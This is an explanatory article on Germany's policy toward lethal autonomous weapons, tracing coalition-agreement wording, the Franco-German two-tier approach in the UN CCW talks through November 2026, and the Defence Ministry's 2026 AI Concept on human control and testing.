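# Germany's position on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI ethics

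## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and what German coalitions promised

Germany rejects weapons that operate completely outside human control and wants an international ban on them. It wants rules for other weapons with autonomous functions, a combination diplomats call the two-tier approach. German delegates argue for it at the United Nations in Geneva, mostly together with their French colleagues. The federal government (Bundesregierung) also wants the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to have weapons that use artificial intelligence. Its written answer to parliament, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), calls introducing them necessary for the forces' ability to defend the country. Whether the two aims are compatible depends on what "human control" means, and German coalitions have described it in different words since 2013.

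### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In Geneva, these weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022) reports that most states there support a similar definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a "weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. A weapon can meet this definition without any AI, using simple sensors and fixed rules.

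The Patriot air-defence system, which the Bundeswehr has operated for more than three decades, is an old example of a weapon that can fire without human approval of each shot. In its automatic mode, the radar detects an incoming object, a computer classifies it by speed and flight path, and the system launches an interceptor unless the crew stops it. The mode exists because a ballistic missile may leave the crew too little time to approve each launch. Crews also sit next to the system and watch a limited stretch of sky, which makes the arrangement fairly easy to justify. However, in Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles.

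The new example is an attack drone that finds its own target. Such drones are a type of loitering munition, which carries a warhead and circles over an area until it dives into a target. Newer models compare the camera image with patterns learned from training data, such as pictures of tanks. Under the definition above, the drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator only sets an area and a type of target and the drone then finds a target and attacks without further approval, but not if an operator looks at the image and approves the target. The difference can be a software setting that nobody can see by inspecting the drone from outside.

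States narrow the definition by adding conditions. China would count only systems that can change or expand their own mission. In 2021, France, with German support, proposed calling a weapon "fully autonomous" only if it can modify its strategic mission as well as select and attack targets. Neither the Patriot nor the drone modifies its strategic mission, so both would fall into the class that France and Germany want to regulate rather than ban.

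### The steps of an attack and the law that applies

Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence of steps, often six, called the kill chain. Soldiers or sensors find a possible target, fix its position and identity, and track it as it moves. Someone then decides whether to attack and with which weapon (the "target" step), the weapon engages, and someone assesses the damage. Software can do part of the work at every step. A program that sorts drone footage, for example, helps find targets but is not an autonomous weapon. The definition applies only when the machine both chooses the target and engages it.

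That boundary is not clear-cut, because a human who approves a target at the fourth step relies on the output of the first three. If the software has labelled a tractor as a rocket launcher, a human who approves the target passes the mistake on.

The legal rules for autonomous weapons come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The relevant ones are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and the Hamburg research group IFAR2 lists distinction, proportionality and precaution as the principles such weapons must be compatible with. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and must spare civilians as well as soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Proportionality requires commanders to call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Precaution means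 that attackers must verify the target, choose the means that endanger civilians least, and stop the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

These duties fall on people, so a commander who sends the drone out for an hour has to judge in advance what it will encounter. This may be manageable over open sea, but over a town a school bus can pull up beside the tank after forty minutes. Then either the drone must detect the change or a person must still be able to intervene. The duty to stop an attack is the hardest of the three to meet with a weapon that nobody is watching.

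Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves, in Germany through the Defence Ministry, and the protocol does not require them to publish the results. Reviewers can measure a shell's range and scatter, but for a drone with learned target recognition they need error rates, which vary with weather, landscape and camouflage. A software update may change those rates, so reviewers also have to decide when an updated drone counts as a new weapon.

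Deputies of the AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked who bears responsibility under international law if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilian targets. The German government replied that a legal assessment is possible only case by case, and added that the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law. The second point does little to answer a question about malfunctions.

### How one state can block a decision in Geneva

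The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. In the mid-1990s, the CCW states preventively banned blinding laser weapons in an additional protocol. This gives supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons a precedent, which a Bundestag printed paper also cites.

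In November 2013 the CCW states agreed to start talks on autonomous weapons the following year. The German defence blog Augen geradeaus!, in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013), joked that the United Nations was following the new German coalition, which had just put the subject into its draft agreement. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussion. Despite the group's name, government delegations negotiate. All parties may take part, but Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues counted only about eighty that did in 2022.

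The GGE decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. It also cannot adopt a treaty. It reports to the conference of the CCW states, which works by consensus too and would have to open negotiations and then accept the text of a binding protocol. A single government can therefore block a protocol at several stages. Russia has used this power to oppose any extension of existing international law, even though it calls meaningful human control indispensable. The United States objects to that term. American officials take "human control" to mean manual intervention in the weapon and prefer "human judgment", because they want to control the weapon's effects.

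After the invasion of Ukraine, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues concluded that the GGE could not regulate anything without Russia, and thought it very likely that states would declare the group a failure after its July 2022 meeting. That forecast was wrong, since the group was still meeting in 2026. They remain right about Russia, which can block any decision as long as the group decides by consensus. States can avoid the consensus rule by going to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding.

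### Who makes German policy

The Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry represent Germany in the GGE, at NATO and at the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that issue non-binding texts. The federal government says that who attends depends on the meeting. The Foreign Office handles treaties and arms control, while the Defence Ministry buys and reviews the weapons, and its forces have to fight with them.

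The Bundestag, the federal parliament, must mandate every armed deployment of the Bundeswehr, and the mandate sets the framework for the operation. When the AfD deputies asked how parliament would decide on the rules of engagement for AI-supported systems "in detail", the government pointed to this framework and promised nothing more. Parliament also votes on large arms purchases and would have to approve a new CCW protocol before Germany could join.

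Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote their analysis for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank that advises the government and parliament. They found that Germany, unlike France, had no national position on autonomous weapons. It had only one sentence in a coalition agreement and a 2018 AI strategy that barely covered military uses. One reason, they suggested, might be differences between the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry, though they did not say what the two disagreed on. The research panel they worked on received money from the Foreign Office, so they were well placed to hear of such differences. Another reason was Germany's habit of waiting for agreement with important partners such as the United States, France and the Netherlands.

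They also said a proper position would specify how much a human must do before and during an attack, and what limits apply in different settings. In a city, for example, a person might have to monitor the weapon and be able to intervene, while an autonomous submarine could need less supervision.

The government's answer of April 2026 only partly fills this gap. The AfD deputies had asked how the two ministries stay coherent when Germany argues for bans in Geneva and helps to write technical standards for autonomous systems at NATO. The government named no joint position paper and attributed the coherence to a "close working relationship" between the responsible units. It sorted weapons into those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous ones beyond human control. It gave no example for any class, so a reader cannot tell where a Patriot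 in automatic mode belongs. The Defence Ministry's AI Concept runs to 46 pages plus annexes, but it covers only that ministry's area and is not a position of the whole government. Judging by this answer, Germany had a position it could repeat in Geneva but still lacked the detail that SWP had asked for in 2022.

### What the coalition agreements promised

A coalition agreement is the programme that parties sign before they govern together. No court enforces it, but ministries treat it as an instruction and the parties hold each other to its wording. The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) wrote the 2013, 2018 and 2025 agreements. The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP wrote the 2021 agreement.

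The *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018) contains the 2018 wording, and the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* contains the next one. CDU, CSU and SPD produced two texts in 2025, a March draft by their foreign and defence policy negotiators, *Konsolidierte Fassung Text für Koalitionsvertrag*, and the final agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland*.

| Text | Decisive words | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, as quoted by Augen geradeaus! | "völkerrechtliche Ächtung vollautomatisierter Waffensysteme", namely those "die dem Menschen die Entscheidung über den Waffeneinsatz entziehen" | Outlawing in international law of fully automated weapon systems that take the decision on using the weapon away from humans |
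| 2018, *Koalitionsvertrag* | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind"; aim: "weltweit ächten" | Autonomous weapon systems that are beyond human disposal; outlaw them worldwide |
| 2021, *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* | "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind"; aim: "internationale Ächtung" | Lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely beyond human disposal; international outlawing |
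| March 2025 draft, CDU, CSU und SPD | "weltweite Ächtung vollautonomer Systeme, die gänzlich außerhalb menschlicher Kontrolle agieren" | Worldwide outlawing of fully autonomous systems that act entirely outside human control |
| 2025 final text, CDU, CSU und SPD | No sentence in the chapter on foreign and defence policy | – |

*Ächtung* means outlawing or proscribing, which states can do in a non-binding political declaration. The 2013 coalition negotiators ruled this out by adding the adjective *völkerrechtlich*, "in international law". The 2018 negotiators dropped the adjective, and SWP (2021) pointed out that, as the pledge was worded, Germany no longer had to seek anything legally binding. Some in the coalition read the wording more strictly. In *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung*, three SPD deputies, Hitschler, Brunner and Weber, called for a ban in international law as the consistent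 way to carry out the pledges of 2013 and 2018. They also described both pledges as being about *lethal* weapons, though neither text uses the word "lethal".

The test for which weapons are meant also changed. In 2013 the test was whether a human makes the decision to use the weapon. This is ambiguous for a drone that searches an area for tanks. The operator chooses the area but the drone picks the tank, so one can argue that a human no longer makes the decision. One can also argue that the commander made it at launch, because *Waffeneinsatz* can mean deploying a weapon as well as firing a single shot. Taken literally, "fully automated" also fits a Patriot in automatic mode better than almost any other weapon, and the negotiators are very unlikely to have wanted to outlaw the Patriot. The 2018 wording dropped "fully" and changed the test to *Verfügung*, the power to decide what is done with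 something. An operator who can call the drone back still has that power, even if the drone picked the tank.

The *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* narrowed the pledge further by adding the words "completely" and "lethal". Under the 2018 text, a drone that had lost its radio link and could no longer be recalled was arguably beyond human disposal. With "completely" added, a government can answer that some human influence remained, because people chose the area, the type of target and the flight time. It is hard to think of a weapon anyone would want to buy that leaves people no such influence. The word "lethal" excluded non-lethal weapons from the pledge. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues objected that these can also cause great suffering and that the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is hard to draw. The three coalition parties also agreed to allow armed drones for the Bundeswehr, which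 did not contradict the pledge because humans steer such drones.

The March 2025 draft kept the narrow version, but replaced "completely" with "entirely" and dropped "lethal". The sentence was in square brackets, which elsewhere in the draft enclose rival versions of the same passage, for example on Israel, so the parties had apparently not agreed on it. The draft does not show which side wanted it. In the final agreement, the foreign and defence chapter has only a general commitment to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a long-term goal. The bracketed paragraph had also included a world without nuclear weapons, a halt to an arms race in space and international rules of conduct for AI, all of which the chapter omits. This looks more like a broad cut to arms control than a decision about autonomous weapons in particular. In the list of technologies the coalition wants for the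 Bundeswehr, the final text adds "(auch kampffähige)", meaning combat-capable ones too, to the draft's "unmanned systems".

The policy continued without the sentence. In April 2026 the Bundesregierung told parliament that it rejects fully autonomous weapon systems "die der Verfügungsgewalt des Menschen entzogen sind" (beyond human power of disposal) and that it works internationally for a *Verbot*. *Verbot* is the ordinary German word for a ban and is firmer than *Ächtung*. This statement, too, omits "lethal", and "fully" has much the same effect as "completely" did in 2021. Because the coalition's foreign and defence chapter contains no matching pledge, the ministries can change this wording again without breaking a promise between the governing parties.

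## The position Germany takes with France in Geneva

The ministries are less free to reword Germany's position in Geneva because Germany made its main proposals there jointly with France, and later with other European states as well. The proposals have become more detailed since 2017, but their reasoning has changed little.

The joint position starts from the question of which states would sign a protocol. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are among the states most likely to build autonomous weapons in large numbers. If they stay out, a wide ban would mainly restrain armies that had no plans for such weapons, plus a few like the Bundeswehr that might one day face an opponent who kept them. A narrow ban that the United States and Russia would accept covers fewer weapons but binds the governments that matter most. German diplomats want to keep the talks in the CCW because all four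 states belong to it. In a paper for the 2024 meeting of the CCW parties, Germany (2024) called the convention "uniquely suited for this difficult endeavour".

The usual counterexample is the 1997 Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel mines. Medium-sized states and campaigners negotiated it outside the CCW, and the stigma it created influenced even some governments that never signed. But the German argument became stronger in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

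The argument still depends on the military powers eventually joining some agreement. Germany has been making them proposals since 2017, so the argument can now be judged against that record.

### From a political declaration to a ban with rules attached

In November 2017, at the GGE's first session, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, an unofficial discussion text. They proposed, as a first step, a political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct could follow, and a committee of technical experts would monitor the technology. None of these measures would impose new legal duties on governments.

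Two years later the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, among them that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) built on these principles and cited the relevant one beside many of its clauses. This was sensible, since American and Russian delegates had already accepted the principles. The outline contained a commitment that Germany still repeats, not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". For other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, it listed conditions that states would implement through national measures.

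Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) turned the Franco-German outline into a joint European working paper, which used the name "two-tier approach". The paper kept most of the 2021 text but dropped the committee of technical experts and a passage on mechanisms by which a weapon could deactivate or destroy itself if it overrode its mission without human approval. It also changed "appropriate/sufficient human control" to "appropriate human control", removing the more demanding word, since "sufficient" implies a minimum.

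### What the 2022 paper would ban and what it would regulate

In the preamble, the seven states reaffirm the CCW as the right forum and international law as the basis, together with "relevant ethical perspectives". They call for a balance between humanitarian concerns and access to technology with civilian uses. To support the ban, they argue that autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with international law are already "de facto prohibited". They infer that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful today.

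A government that accepts the ban gives up only weapons it could not lawfully have used. This makes the ban easy to join but also makes it hard to say what the ban would change. The main addition is that states would promise not to develop, produce or acquire these weapons, as well as not to use them.

The ban would also cover very little. Like the coalition pledge of 2021, it is limited by the word "completely", and its reference to a chain of command narrows it further. Read literally, it applies only to weapons that are outside both human control and a chain of command. A drone that a commander has launched is inside such a chain, however little anyone can influence it afterwards. The ban would cover a weapon that launched itself, and perhaps one that abandoned its mission and chose another.

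Almost everything therefore depends on the rules for the remaining weapons, which follow a weapon through its life:

| Stage | What people would have to do | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Development and purchase | Test and certify the weapon, evaluate how reliable and predictable it is, and review its legality | None stated |
| Deployment | Set rules of engagement, the objective, the types of target, and limits in space and time | The limits may vary with the situation |
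| Use | Judge distinction, proportionality and precaution; approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters; keep communication links and the ability to switch the weapon off | "unless technically not feasible" |
| After an attack | Review what the weapon did, investigate credible allegations, discipline or prosecute suspects | The review may lapse if it is technically or operationally not feasible |

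Two duties apply throughout. Developers, commanders and operators must each understand the weapon well enough, for their role, to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. Human responsibility can never pass to a machine, so states need doctrine, training and a chain of command in which people answer for the decision to deploy. A final clause covers safeguards for safety and security but gives no details.

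Some of these requirements are demanding. Manufacturers of a drone with learned target recognition would struggle to show that its operators can explain why it attacked one vehicle and not another. But no clause requires a person to approve each target. The closest provision is that humans should "take critical decisions over the use of force". The examples given are approval of changes to the mission, communication links and the off-switch, so launching the drone with its limits set can probably count as the critical decision.

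The exception for the off-switch is the weakest part. Armies want drones that find their own targets mainly for places where the enemy jams radio links, and jamming also prevents anyone from switching the drones off remotely. A government could call deactivation "technically not feasible" in the same conditions for which it bought the weapon. The drafters may have meant something narrower, such as a missile in its last seconds of flight, but they did not specify this.

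### Declaration or treaty

Neither working paper specifies what legal form the rules should take. Their sponsors refer to a "normative and operational framework", which could be a protocol, a declaration or a list of recommendations.

The main objection in Germany was that a political declaration was too weak. The Greens and the Left, both in opposition from 2017 to 2021, held this view, as did campaigners for a treaty. A government that has signed a declaration can tell its critics that it has already acted. Both parties brought motions to the Bundestag, which rejected them. The objection also had some sympathy inside the coalition, where the three SPD deputies quoted earlier wanted a ban in international law.

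The government replied that the declaration was only a first step. It argued that a demand for treaty negotiations would have failed under the CCW's consensus rule, and that a treaty made elsewhere would have lacked the states it was supposed to restrain. This was a fair description of the CCW, but it left unclear how a declaration would lead to a treaty, since the same states could block the next step too.

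The Greens had the chance to try a different approach when Annalena Baerbock, a member of the party, became foreign minister in December 2021. The seven-state paper, which dates from her time in office, is more specific than the 2017 proposal about what states must do but leaves the legal form just as open. A party probably sees the question differently when it has to reach a consensus that includes Russia.

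By 2024 Germany was using firmer language, telling the CCW parties that it would work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and towards rules for weapons with autonomous functions, both within the convention. It also thanked Austria, which had sponsored a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where states vote by majority. The German delegation was pleased that the resolution underlined the central role of the GGE, and hoped that a meeting in New York the following year would "complement" the group's work. Germany was treating the General Assembly process as support for the consensus-based talks in the GGE, while some campaigners see it as the way to escape the need for consensus.

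### Germany joins the states that want to negotiate

Since 2024 the GGE had been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it was drafting rules without knowing whether they would be legally binding.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states (39 CCW parties and three observers). According to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), these states considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. Germany and France both joined the statement, as did Austria, which had led the push for a treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom did not. Germany had previously waited for broad agreement, so publicly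 siding with the states that wanted to negotiate was a real step. However, the statement asked for "an instrument", and signing it did not commit Germany to a treaty.

The text these states endorsed also drew the ban differently from the Franco-German papers. The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The European Union's delegation later expressed support for the rolling text's prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, have effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, or cannot meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. None of these tests depends on whether a weapon is "completely outside human control". The test on effects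 may reach further than the German formula, because it would rule out a drone whose behaviour over a town nobody can predict, even if a commander launched it and remains in the chain of command.

Support for negotiating on this basis kept growing, from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, more than half of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so they could not open negotiations by majority vote.

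### The September 2026 session and the dispute over constant control

The GGE began its last session under its old mandate on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the German ambassador's response on the second day to the chair's suggestion that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should say it engages targets "with lethal force". Israel and Greece welcomed the addition. Belgium and Denmark worried that it would exclude some weapons, and Canada and Norway preferred plain "force". Germany was more flexible on this point than several of its neighbours. Its ambassador, who had promised "utmost flexibility", could accept the addition as long as another sub-paragraph stayed as it was. The Japanese delegate understood that sub-paragraph to keep weapons whose use kills nobody within the definition.

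The delegates also argued over an exclusion from the definition for weapons whose specific target or group of targets people had already determined. Norway's delegate gave the examples of a vehicle with a known licence plate and a convoy of tanks on a particular road. On that reading, a drone sent to look for any tank in an area would still count as autonomous. Brazil feared that states would use the exclusion for weapons whose operators knew the target but did not know the circumstances in which the weapon would strike. It wanted the exclusion to require that people had determined those circumstances as well, and Germany leaned towards that wording.

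Agreement on human control was harder to reach. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", and adding that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. The American delegate welcomed the new word order because the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and weapons have contained automated controls for decades. Portugal's delegate warned that the new phrase could allow control without a human.

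In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) reported that Germany had said in Geneva that permanent direct human control is not necessary. Eckert presents this as part of a German push for more latitude.

The intervention alone is weak evidence of such a push. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland and Switzerland accepted the same point, and even the representative of Stop Killer Robots said the text did not mean constant direct control. The 2022 paper had not required such control either, and a Patriot in automatic mode works without it.

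The more important disagreement was over what should replace constant control. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Switzerland added that an assessment before launch is insufficient unless technical and operational measures give it practical effect. Türkiye asked to restore the sentence about constant direct control without the Irish condition, and to let a weapon complete its mission when communications fail. A German delegate who rejects constant control could side with either Ireland or Türkiye. The 2022 paper does not settle which, because it calls for an off-switch but exempts states that cannot provide one.

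The group adopted its report by consensus after negotiating through the night. According to Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, American and Russian delegates pressed for softer wording until the end, and the United States mainly wanted latitude on human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work, including the definition and the protections for civilians.

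Rohrbach (2026) lists further losses in *Maschine am Abzug*. The negotiators removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights, and the requirement that a human check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or deleted passages on applying existing law, such as those on when a state must review a weapon again after a software update.

Some of these cuts affected Germany's own proposals. The Franco-German outline and the seven-state paper had both included the reference to ethics and made legal review a condition for every weapon with autonomous functions. Germany's approach requires concessions to keep the military powers in the talks. In return, it got a text that the United States and Russia did not block but that does not bind them.

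### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted the most ambitious plan. According to Løvold's (2026) *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an expert group open to all parties would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Peru, which chaired the responsible committee, suggested a slower schedule with a new protocol by 2028. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a consensus rule that preserved their veto, and an extension without a firm deadline.

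None of the sponsors of the 2022 paper, including Germany and France, sponsored the seven-state plan, though this does not mean they opposed it. Rohrbach counts Germany among the supporters of binding rules, and Germany had said in 2025 that it was ready to negotiate. But on a treaty with a deadline, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had taken over the initiative in Europe that France and Germany held in 2017.

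The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November. According to *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), a dpa report in taz, diplomats could not agree on a concrete mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Nearly 100 countries had wanted one, and the United States was among those opposed. They settled on a two-year mandate to begin drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

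Both descriptions are defensible. The old task was to formulate elements for an instrument, and drafting the instrument itself goes further. Yet nine years after France and Germany proposed a declaration that everyone could sign, the United States has still not agreed even to aim for a binding text. Germany argued that the military powers might join a narrow ban, but so far none of them has said it would. The new drafts can still become either a protocol or a political declaration.

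## The Defence Ministry's case for responsible use

While the Geneva drafts still lack an agreed legal form, the German Defence Ministry (Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, BMVg) already has its own rules. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), known as the AI Concept, took effect on 9 April 2026 and covers everything from office software to weapons. The public version is largely the same as a classified one.

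The ministry argues that existing law already governs military AI and that the Bundeswehr must not be slower than its opponents. It says engineers and commanders can keep people responsible through design, testing and a clear chain of command.

### Why existing law might be enough

Humanitarian law regulates what an attacker does, whatever the weapon. A commander who orders an attack on a crowded market has to answer for it whether a gunner or a program aimed the weapon. The rules therefore apply to technology that nobody foresaw in 1977, whereas a treaty that describes particular software could be out of date before it enters into force. Most military AI does tasks such as translating documents, predicting when an engine needs repair or sorting images, and never fires a weapon. The BMVg complains that public debate often wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with LAWS.

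The ministry's definition of LAWS, agreed with the Foreign Office and given in a footnote, is very narrow. The weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. This excludes a drone that hunts tanks, as well as one that attacks soldiers but cannot learn. None of the coalition agreements defined LAWS this narrowly. If German diplomats used this definition in Geneva, they would further narrow a ban that already covers very little.

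The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, on the grounds that international law is more suitable. The ministry wants its staff to check in each case whether the exemption applies, because disclosure duties could expose secrets and paperwork could delay new capabilities. But it warns them that software is not exempt merely because the ministry uses it, so a program that ranks job applicants may face stricter external rules than one that helps to select targets.

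In January 2026, deputies of the Left party asked the government about Lavender, a program that, according to media reports, the Israeli army used to score people in Gaza as suspected militants. They asked whether knowingly accepting up to 100 civilian victims per attack is illegal, and what minimum requirements such systems must meet. *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026) combines the reply to these questions with the reply to several others. The government answered that military AI is subject to existing international law and that human control is central. It pointed to the Article 36 reviews and acknowledged that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final check.

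It gave no minimum requirements and no view on the 100 victims. Existing law may well be sufficient in theory, but soldiers and software developers need to know how their government interprets it.

### Human control without human interaction

The AI Concept's ethical chapter starts from *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's leadership doctrine, which binds soldiers to the values of the constitution. It also adopts NATO's principles for responsible AI, including lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. People are to keep control over critical decisions, with AI as a supporting tool. Staff must be able to spot implausible results, and in critical areas they must keep practising without AI in case an enemy disrupts it.

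The BMVg also wants to reassess its ethical principles continuously and adjust them if necessary, taking into account that normative preferences change in crises and conflicts. This is realistic about war, but it gives the ministry a reason to relax its standards in the situations where they matter most.

The ministry cites the Paris Declaration of February 2025, a political text on AI-enabled weapons in which Germany committed itself to context-appropriate human judgement and control over the use of military force, within a responsible chain of command. It adds that human control is not the same as human interaction ("Menschliche Kontrolle ist dabei nicht gleichzusetzen mit menschlicher Interaktion"). In its view, people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea,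 far from civilians, than in a city.

There is a good argument for this distinction. Suppose a frigate's captain sets the ship's defences to fire automatically for ten minutes, only at missiles and only in one sector of the sky. The captain has decided to use force, knows roughly what the system will do and can answer for the result, even though nobody approves each shot. By contrast, someone who approves a target every few seconds interacts with the weapon constantly but may control very little. The Left's deputies cited media reports that Israeli operators often had only about 20 seconds to intervene. A rule that only required a person to press a button would permit this.

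If interaction is optional, however, control has to come from somewhere else. The BMVg lists nine conditions under which, in the German and French view, people have enough of it:

- They are properly trained.
- They understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it.
- They can evaluate and observe its reliability.
- They can set and validate the rules for its use.
- They fix the mission's objective, types of target, duration and area.
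- They test and certify the weapon and protect it against unwanted access.
- They carry out the Article 36 review.
- They bear responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violations of the law.
- They use it only within a responsible human chain of command.

Most of the measures the ministry lists take place before launch. The list leaves out the communication links, the off-switch and the human approval of mission changes that the seven-state paper of 2022 called for. The ministry introduces the list with "among other things", so it may still require them for particular weapons. But NATO's principles include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly, and the ministry's summary of those principles omits this too.

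### What changed after 2020

In 2020 the government answered an earlier set of questions from the Left party in Bundestag paper 19/19638. In the central passage, which Eckert quotes, the government said that a human must continue to decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "als solcher mit seinen Grenzen und Auflagen" (as such, with its limits and conditions). In particular, humans must continue to decide on the use of lethal force and bear responsibility for it.

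Much of this is still policy. A ministry spokeswoman told Eckert in September 2026 that the decision to use military force remains with humans, and the AI Concept also makes people responsible for the use of weapons. The quoted passage did not clearly require human approval of each target. Like the 2013 coalition pledge, it could be read as counting the launch as the human decision.

The ministry now says openly what the older wording only allowed. In 2020 a reader could still take "the decision on using lethal force" to mean a decision about each attack. The AI Concept rules out that reading, because it states that some uses need no human interaction and that how much is needed depends on the setting. The 2020 passage was an answer to parliament, while the AI Concept is a regulation for the people who plan, buy and operate the Bundeswehr's equipment. They can now cite it when they order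 a weapon that attacks without approval of each target.

Eckert concludes that the ministry now interprets human control more broadly. That fairly describes the wording, but the Patriot's automatic mode shows that the practice is much older. The ministry declined to tell him which steps of the kill chain a human must take, but gave examples of firing without further human interaction.

### Testing, approval and records

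The ministry responds to doubts about unsupervised weapons by calling for thorough checks before they are used. For a drone with learned target recognition, developers would have to train the model on documented data. Specialists not directly involved in development would then validate it on separate data, including how it behaves when inputs change or something fails. The model would then be tested on a third dataset that must not have been used before. For high-risk systems, the ministry requires "zero-failure tests" as a minimum, presumably cases that the model must never get wrong.

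The drone then undergoes a conformity check, which covers the law, NATO's principles and ethical norms, before it can receive its permit for use. The Article 36 review takes place separately. Retraining the model requires a new validation, and a substantial change requires a new conformity check. In safety-critical applications, the system must record every decision path so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. This is an advantage over a human gunner, who leaves no comparable record.

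Tests have limits, though, because an enemy can create conditions that are missing from the test data. The ministry therefore wants to retrain models and update them even during missions, once they have passed validation again. It wants weapons in particular to be adapted relatively often. Reviewers will face pressure to classify many of these changes as not substantial, because each substantial change requires another conformity check.

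The supervision is also unfinished, as the BMVg has yet to write its detailed rules on AI risks and the checklist for regular audits. A new council of AI officers coordinates the work but does not take over anyone's existing responsibilities. The text also requires a clearly named responsible person "oder Systemkomponente" (or system component) for every decision, which is odd in a text about human responsibility. The drafters probably meant that investigators should be able to trace an output to the software that produced it. Read literally, though, the phrase contradicts the Franco-German principle that responsibility can never pass to a machine.

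### The argument for speed

Bundeswehr (2026), a page for the general public on ethical standards, describes a faster battlefield on which armies process information from satellites and drones almost in real time. It says that those who use AI effectively gain an advantage. This is hard to dispute in air defence, where an attacker can send twenty missiles at once. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on the radar 25 kilometres away arrives in less than a minute and a half.

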